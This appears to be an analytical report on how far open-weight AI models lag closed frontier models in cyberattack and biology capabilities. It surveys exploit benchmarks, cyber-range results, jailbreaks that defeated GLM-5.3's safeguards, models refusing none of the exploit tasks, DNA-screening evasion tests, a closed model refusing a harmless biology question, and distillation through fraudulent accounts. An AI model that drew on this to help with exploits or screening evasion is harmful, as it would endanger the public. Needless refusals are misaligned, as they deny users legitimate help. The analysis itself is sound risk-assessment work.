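In the same month, one model finished a 20-hour network attack and failed to build a single complete browser exploit. The network attack took place on a cyber range, which contains an intentional path through weak systems, and an attacker can get a long way by patiently finding and following that path. Taking over a modern browser requires deeper technical skill. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail in "hacking" can therefore vary widely depending on which of these tasks is meant.

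The institutes did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months. Its hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and its combined score is based only on ExploitBench, so the margin of error is wide.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. This is Z.ai's own figure, and the company had earlier placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, only for CAISI to find it well below Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

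In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai had released the weights at the end of August, after a two-week delay for safety testing. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in April, about four months before that release. If CAISI is right, open-weight models caught up with April's jump in ability about as quickly as they had caught up with the February level.

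Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September. It described GLM-5.3 as strongly capable of building complete exploits on its own, like Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

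A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would often differ by ten. The results are consistent with anything from Mythos Preview being six percentage points better to GLM-5.3 being three points better.

Anthropic also tested models on 100 tasks from an internal test in which the model has to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them, and GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, and that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero. The numbers are small enough for chance to matter, since a model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero about one time in twenty. Together with the ExploitBench results, though, these results suggest that GLM-5.3 could do something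 no earlier open-weight model could.

I'm less sure that it had caught up with Mythos Preview, because both models did surprisingly badly in Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in only 14% of attempts on ExploitBench. In the July tests by AISI and CAISI, the most capable American models gained full control on nearly half of the same 41 flaws. Those may have included models other than Mythos Preview, and the testers may have counted successes differently or allowed the models more work on each flaw. A set-up in which Mythos Preview succeeds more often could also reveal a gap between the two models that didn't appear in Anthropic's tests.

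Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was considering a stock market listing and seeking regulation when the study came out. But a near-tie between a free model and the one Anthropic had kept back isn't especially flattering to the company, and CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag supports roughly the same conclusion.

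The security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 further from the frontier. It tested the model on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which an attacker has to choose a route through a network, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. The Straits Times compares this with a separate assessment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, although the two sets of scenarios weren't identical.

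Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was level with GLM-5.3, the lag on long attacks would be over eight months. This is a loose inference, because later closed models may have been the first to do everything GLM-5.3 did. A lag that long would fit AISI's finding that open-weight models trail further on long attacks than on short tasks.

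In October, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its hacking index, the Cyber ECI. Whether this conflicts with CAISI's figure of four months depends on whether Epoch's lag is counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights or from Epoch's publication in mid-October. Counting from the release gives a date around February, the time of Opus 4.6, which would mean GLM-5.3 was well short of Mythos Preview. Counting from publication gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, which would put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview.

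Lyptus Research's estimate, from 291 tasks, falls between these figures at 5.7 months.

### What an attempt costs

Open-weight models are cheaper to run, and an attacker can spend the savings on more attempts. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run GLM-5.2 almost twice or V4 Pro about 70 times.

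Seventy attempts help little if the model gets stuck in the same place every time. AISI therefore also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28.

Those were the easier tasks. On harder ones a model fails sometimes, and if each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is

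*c / p*.

GLM-5.2's attempts cost about 40% as much as those of Opus 4.6. If that ratio held on harder tasks, GLM-5.2 would remain cheaper wherever it succeeded at least 40% as often as Opus 4.6. V4 Pro would remain cheaper than Opus 4.5 even if it succeeded only about a fortieth as often. These comparisons assume that a failed attempt loses the attacker only money, which is unrealistic on a live network, where a failure can alert the people who run it.

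In one example from Anthropic's study, researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this cost only $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention.

All these prices are for models run on a commercial service. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and cautions that real costs may vary. The prices also leave out the cost of the hardware an attacker would need to run a private copy.

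### Why the tests disagree

The table collects the estimates for particular models.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | over 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | about 4 months |
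| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the kind of task matters, because the tester and the model stayed the same and the lag still changed by almost three months. A simple calculation suggests why long attacks separate models more. If a model completes each step with probability *q*, and the steps are equally hard, it completes all 32 with probability

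*q³²*.

Kimi K3's one success in ten would then correspond to a success rate of about 93% per step, and seven in ten to about 99%. The two models would be six points apart on a test of single steps but are 60 points apart on the full attack. Real steps aren't equally hard, and GLM-5.2 stalled at a particular point rather than failing at random, but small weaknesses do add up this way over a long task.

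**Token limits** seem to matter less than one might expect, at least for short tasks. AISI repeated its comparison with the full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. On the ranges, AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ between models. An attacker with $85 could buy nearly twice as many tokens for GLM-5.2 as for Opus 4.6. The extra tokens would help only if the model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

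**Tools and tuning.** A model needs other software to run commands and return the results, and the quality of that software affects its score. CAISI used a standard agent program for its puzzles. For ExploitBench, it used a version adjusted to resemble the official set-up and let each model send up to 300 messages per flaw. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A determined attacker could adjust the prompts and tools and train the model further on hacking, so the lag in practice may be a little shorter than measured.

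Models' memory of their training data can shorten the measured lag. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported what the model had already found. Pogorelec reports that closed models also drew on remembered code, and that cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. Memory may still favour whichever model is newer. ExploitBench uses real flaws whose fixes are public, and a model released in August could have learned about more of them than one released in April.

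An open-weight model could therefore look closer to the frontier on known flaws than it would be on new ones. But memory can't fully explain GLM-5.3's performance, because Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and other common software. They worked alongside the model, so the results are evidence of what it can do with expert help and don't measure a lag.

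The reported lag depends partly on which closed model is used for comparison. AISI looked for an older closed model with similar results, while the joint study of Kimi K3 compared it with the best closed models of the day. The joint study could therefore give the impression that open-weight models were much further behind than AISI had found, although Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. CAISI and Epoch also disagree about whether hacking is a relative strength of open-weight models. CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking than for general ability, while Epoch found a longer lag for hacking than the four months on its general index. They tested different models in different months, so both could be right.

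AISI's ranges have no staff watching the network and no defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The results therefore overstate what every model could do against a well-defended company. The effect on the lag is less clear. Open-weight models may also trail in stealth, in which case the lag against a well-defended target would be longer than AISI measured.

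Some of these estimates come from companies with commercial interests. Anthropic and Z.ai sell AI models and tested their own or a rival's, and Irregular is a private security company. AISI, CAISI and Epoch don't sell models, which is a reason to give their estimates more weight. CAISI is part of a government with its own interest in the comparison, but its estimate of a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

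**Safeguards.** For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters, which are on in the public versions, to measure the most the models could do. The open-weight models' safeguards were much weaker. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's safeguards test, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and that the same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards on.

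For an attacker without approved access to an unfiltered Mythos Preview, it also matters how the open-weight GLM-5.3 compares with public closed models. Those models may refuse to help, and an attacker who can't get past their safeguards may already be able to do more with GLM-5.3.

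## The lag in biology and chemistry

Testers put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. The nearest equivalent for biology is "a few months", which comes from one evaluation of one model. There is barely any comparison for chemistry.

Part of the reason is that testers can let a model attack a cyber range to see whether the attack works, but nobody can safely do the same with a pathogen. Biology testers therefore mostly ask questions and judge written plans. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of when models refuse biology requests, lists small size and narrow coverage among the weaknesses of existing biosecurity tests. Governments have also published more on hacking, the focus of UK AISI / CAISI's tests of Kimi K3.

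### GLM-5.2 against closed models

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology in 2026 and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could help with either legitimate research or building a weapon. Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that test on it.

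"A few months" is hard to turn into a number. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after GPT-5.5, so the phrase could mean that GLM-5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.5 or that it matched an older closed model.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives exact scores on two general science benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience. They cover biology, chemistry and physics but don't test anything specific to weapons.

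| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |

The standard errors are about two to three points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. Even so, GLM-5.2 was much closer to the frontier in science than in hacking, trailing Mythos Preview by 8.5 points on FrontierScience and by 36 on ExploitBench. In CAISI's earlier tests, Opus 4.6 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond and 72% on FrontierScience, which would put GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. This estimate is rough because GPQA-Diamond doesn't distinguish Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.8, and most leading models now score near its maximum.

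CAISI also asked models a private set of sensitive biology questions to see whether they would answer. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much and often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI tested the models as users would get them. The American models had their developers' external filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its refusal training, as it would on a private server. CAISI left that training in place, so an attacker who removed it could expect more answers. CAISI scored compliance and detail without checking accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted the same as a detailed right one, and the results can't show how much a malicious user would have learned.

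### Later open-weight models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives biology results for newer models. Reflection compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with 12 others, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of the tests measure knowledge.

| Test | What it covers | Expert reference score | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
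| World-Class Biology | Research problems with written answers | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

On all the tests except World-Class Biology, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it chooses every correct statement and no others. Random guessing would score well under 10%, so 50% or 60% is a strong result. All 13 models beat the expert reference on human pathogens, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. The experts answered questions matched to their own fields, which if anything should have helped them.

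These results show that open-weight models have passed the expert reference scores, so those scores no longer help to distinguish the best open-weight models from closed ones. The results don't measure the lag, because Reflection didn't test any closed models.

The tests don't rank the open-weight models reliably either. Each has between 96 and 200 questions, and a score of about 50% on 107 questions has a standard error of nearly five points. Kimi K3 scored 50.5% on virology, six points below the older GLM-5.2, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The World-Class Biology results are a little more informative. GLM-5.3, which CAISI had called the most capable open-weight model for hacking, scored 37.5%, about the same as V4 Pro and ten points below Kimi K3. The best open-weight model for hacking may not be the best for biology, and a lag measured in one subject may not apply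 to the other.

Reflection also ran two tasks from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology work that a model does with software tools. One task is to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten examples at least once in three attempts. The other tests whether a model can get dangerous sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. Three language models marked these answers and nobody ordered or made any DNA, so the score measures how plausible the designs looked.

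Reflection AI concluded that releasing Beam would have a limited effect on the risk of biological or chemical weapons. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but Beam did come eleventh of 13 on both ABC-Bench tasks. However, it came first on human pathogens by a fraction of a point.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a harmless biology question. An expert molecular biologist, a colleague of the author, asked several models to research a method for preparing clinical samples and graded their reports. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85% at their maximum effort settings, and the closed model Claude Opus 5 got 75% at a high setting. Claude Opus 5.5, also closed, refused on biosecurity grounds. One question and one grader can't establish that the open-weight models had caught up.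 The refusal matters more here, because safeguards strict enough to block that question give honest biologists a reason to use open-weight models. Someone with bad intentions who can't get past the safeguards has the same reason, even if the closed model is more capable.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer about to publish weights needs to know what the model could do after an attacker has retrained it. To test this, in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biological and hacking misuse and compared it with closed and open-weight models. Tse and colleagues now describe this kind of worst-case testing as a necessary step for open-weight releases.

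*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already public, performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

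OpenAI released gpt-oss after its researchers concluded that the model might add a little to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models. They thought the risk was acceptable because the fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for biology, and only slightly better than models attackers could already download.

The first reason doesn't apply to the models released since. *BioTIER* collects developers' classifications, which show that the closed frontier has moved into the range developers consider dangerous. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic applies extra protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't think the model crosses its higher threshold, which covers helping experts create new ones.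 Google rated Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, though Gemini 3 Pro reached the level that triggers an alert.

Open-weight developers have meanwhile released DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Most estimates put the lag in general ability at four to eight months. If the lag in biology were the same, open-weight models would have reached GPT-5.5's level between August and December 2026. The comparisons that would show whether biology follows the general lag are missing.

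The second reason has a different weakness. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared Meta's coding model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. The coding model did no better than they did in biology and chemistry, so the report concluded that an open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. That reasoning is sensible for a single release, but every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk can add up.

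### Test scores and laboratory work

Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. Someone following a model's instructions still has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and notice when something has gone wrong, and they often can't describe the problem.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use language models and the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the work, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet-only group.

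The models clearly didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but so few novices succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. The results are consistent both with the models making no difference and with their doubling a novice's chance of finishing.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which seriously limits what it can show about today's closed frontier. It is more useful for assessing open-weight models. If they trail closed models in biology by less than a year, the best ones available now are at least as capable as the closed models the participants used. The trial gives some reassurance about open-weight models from early 2026, but much less about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

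*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a larger study, examined planning, which a novice could do without a laboratory. With a model's help, 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts rated them. The model crossed thresholds the researchers had set beforehand, but stopped crossing them after its developer added protections. Nobody carried out the plans, so a good rating means only that an expert found the plan convincing.

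The two studies are compatible, because a model may help people plan and still leave them unable to do the laboratory work. Better planning might matter more to an attacker who has laboratory skills or can hire someone who does, but neither study tested such people.

### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can undo refusal training because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. With filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents from the data before training, so the model never learns what was in them. An attacker then has to find that material and teach it to the model.

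Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. In the experiments they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had added protections afterwards, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. By contrast, researchers have defeated leading methods of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. This suggests that those methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

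Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking because much of what a model would need to help with a biological weapon is specialised knowledge, found in a fairly small part of the scientific literature. A developer can leave that out and still sell a good model. Hacking draws on ordinary programming, which many customers are paying for, and a model that can repair software has already learned a lot about how it breaks. A model can also improve at hacking through practice, as GLM-5.3 did, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Checking laboratory work in biology is not as quick or easy.

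An attacker can get around filtering by giving the model the missing documents or letting it search for them. A capable model may then be able to use the documents even though it wasn't trained on them. This takes more effort and some idea of what to look for, so filtering should hinder novices more than well-funded experts. Filtering may also do little to reduce a model's performance on the design tasks in ABC-Bench, which depend partly on general programming and using software tools.

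Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't yet know exactly which documents produce which abilities. Filtering may therefore leave the danger in place, or remove so much that the model becomes less useful to people developing vaccines or diagnosing infections. *ABC-Bench* suggests gated access as a compromise for some skills, including the design of DNA fragments, but recommends suppressing the ability to evade DNA screening in all models. An open-weight developer could publish a filtered model and give accredited researchers access to a less filtered version through an interface.

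Filtering doesn't seem to have had much effect yet. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on pathogens that specialists chose for their potential use in weapons, so the models kept a good deal of practical knowledge, whatever their developers removed. If the leading open-weight developers filtered successfully, the lag in dangerous biology could grow even while their models caught up in everything else. All of them would have to filter, because one capable unfiltered release would end that lag.

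## Why open models trail, and whether the lag will last

Open-weight models trail mainly because the companies that make them have less computing power. The gap in computing power alone would put them even further behind, but copied methods, distillation and heavier training in the final stages probably reduce the lag. A company's decision to publish or withhold a single model can also change the lag by months.

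### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI publishes estimates of it for some of the models on its index.

| Model | Weights | Released | Operations (trillion trillion) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
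| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | April 2026 | 9.7 | no score |

Epoch calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and is more confident about the others. If the figures are roughly right, GPT-5 took nearly seven times as much compute as V4 Pro. Compute alone doesn't determine scores, since Grok 4 apparently took over seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower.

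Companies use most of their compute for experiments, so their total compute budgets matter more than the size of any one training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger.

A shortage of compute almost certainly lengthens the lag. It is harder to tell by how much, partly because outsiders don't know how many chips the Chinese developers have. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

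### Falling requirements

A developer with less compute can still match an older model, because training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, and a closed model took *r* times as much compute as the open-weight model that later matched it. The expected lag is then

*L = h × log₂ r*.

Every doubling of *r* adds *h* months. Estimates of *h* vary widely.

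| Comparison | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers as good as AlexNet, an early neural network | 2012 to 2019 | about 15 months |
| Image classifiers, later study | 2012 to 2022 | 9 months |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 | 2023 to 2024 | 8 months or less |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2025 to 2026 | about 3 months |

The image-classifier estimates come from studies that Pilz and colleagues cite. The other two are simple calculations from Epoch's table. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the compute and scored 7 points higher, so matching GPT-4 would have taken even less. CAISI rated V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Two pairs of models are weak evidence, and the last figure also depends on a speculative estimate.

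If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a sevenfold difference in compute should produce a lag of about 22 months. V4 Pro's lag was less than half that. Even if GPT-5 took only half as much compute as Epoch estimates, the expected lag would still be 14 months. Either methods have been improving much faster than they did before 2025, or open-weight developers have had help that this calculation leaves out.

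Costs fall faster than compute requirements because chips improve too. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If the compute requirement halves every nine months, the cost halves about every six and a half months.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money.

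By their argument, efficiency gains alone won't end the lag. If every developer benefits equally, *r* stays the same, and the lag changes only if the halving time does. The lag should shrink if smaller developers close the compute gap, and grow if the leaders increase their spending faster than smaller developers do. In 2023 Pilz and colleagues expected the leaders to pull further ahead. Training GPT-3 had cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The leading companies were also publishing fewer of their methods, and some were designing their own chips.

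They also described an exception, in which better performance stops being useful, so the leaders gain little by improving further and everyone else catches up. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a lead in that field is no longer very useful.

Events in 2025 and 2026 support the main prediction. OpenAI had the first reasoning models, and the large jumps in hacking ability came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI found that reasoning models have raised the frontier more than twice as fast as other models did. Open-weight models improved too, but stayed behind. The exception also appears in the tests. Open-weight models are close to the frontier on GPQA-Diamond, where most leading models score near the maximum, but as recently as July they were much further behind on building exploits.

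There is less evidence that the lag is widening as expected. Epoch reported in April 2026 that the difference in training compute between open-weight and frontier models had grown, though not dramatically, and that the lag looked roughly constant. Pilz and colleagues also assume, in their basic model, that developers can use only what they train themselves. When Pilz and colleagues relax that assumption, they discuss how customers can use a strong model through an API. A rival can also use an API to collect training data.

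For misuse, the access effect can matter more than which model is most capable. An attacker who only needs a model good enough to take over an old browser gains nothing extra from using a frontier model.

### Copying the leaders

Epoch considers three ways a company could make up for a shortage of compute: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on other companies' outputs. Each shortens the lag only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one.

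Inventing better methods probably doesn't make up for having less compute. A shortage of chips pushes developers such as DeepSeek to find methods that need less compute, but testing those methods takes compute too. Richer companies can also hire more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying an advance is easier than making it first, because a company that knows something is possible can focus on achieving it. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information about how it worked. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1. But even a developer that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The leaders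 can also copy their followers, and published weights make that easier, so Epoch doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag moves in cycles. A closed developer takes the lead with an advance, then loses it as others work out what the developer did. They chose a set of tests for each of three periods and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of the period. Among reasoning models, the May 2025 update of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. Among models that work as agents, such as coding assistants, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

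They conclude that the catch-up time halves each period. Three periods are little evidence for such a trend, especially since the researchers chose the boundaries and tests themselves. Going from 8.5 months to 6 isn't a halving either, and GPT-5.2 was the stronger of the two closed models on their tests. Another reason for caution is that they still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined measure.

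### Distillation

Distillation, as companies now use the word, means training a model on a large number of answers produced by a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies doing it with American models whose terms forbid it.

DeepSeek's experiments show how well distillation can work. The company distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using about 4 billion tokens. The largest scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA-Diamond, the largest scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. DeepSeek had full access to the model it was distilling, which a company working through a rival's API lacks.

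Epoch estimates from this and other evidence that distillation can cut the compute developers need severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The savings were very large on MATH and much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, so a distilled model can look better on a particular test than it is in general. Distillation also can't replace the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need.

V4 Pro was expected to take 22 months but took eight and a half, and a saving of a little over threefold would be enough to explain the difference. Distillation could therefore account for all of it, but so could copied methods or an error in Epoch's figure for GPT-5. No public evidence shows how much each contributed.

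Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Epoch calculates that if an exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, MiniMax alone could have obtained 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. In the complaint, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, it said Chinese developers had moved from copying a model's written reasoning to longer processes that also generate, clean and rank training data. In September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese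 lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of the practice. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported that OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

These figures measure how much data the developers allegedly took, but not how much that data improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out this limit.

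Anthropic says that its rivals' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", as quoted in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026). The company was arguing for export controls, on the grounds that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The review found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, often to produce a small, cheap model for a particular job. Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* notes that American companies use the same methods to train their own open-weight models.

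One of two partial tests of how much open-weight models depend on distillation concerns hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude should pick up general skills but not hacking skills. The Decoder suggests this is why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. The explanation fits, but a few weeks later GLM-5.3 improved sharply at building exploits, which its developer, Z.ai, attributes to practice in training environments. Blocking hacking requests may therefore slow competitors but not stop them.

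The other test came when Anthropic tightened its defences. The company said early evidence showed that this had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If open-weight developers had depended on Claude, the lag should have grown. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, was only about two months behind on one general index. IBTimes UK repeats a report, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot had switched to distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is true, the defences shifted distillation to another company's model, and nobody has yet seen what happens when all the leading models are hard to distil.

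### Better training on the same base

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, including letting it practise tasks and rewarding success. GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of how much post-training can improve a model. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and added more practice environments, tasks and compute, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering.

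Those are the company's own results, but outside tests confirm a large gain in hacking ability. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, so a developer that already has a good base model can make a large advance in less time than Epoch allows for a new training run.

This may not shorten the lag in general, since Anthropic and OpenAI can do the same with more compute. It matters most for skills that a computer can check, such as building exploits. An open-weight developer can focus its limited compute on one such skill and nearly catch up there, while remaining well behind on others. Z.ai says that hacking ability improved faster than it expected, so even the developer may get little warning.

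### What developers choose to release

Closed developers have always held models back for a while. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable, its public counterpart with strict limits on hacking. Holding a model back hides part of the lag from outside testers. It probably also makes the real lag longer, because rivals can't distil a model until they have access to it.

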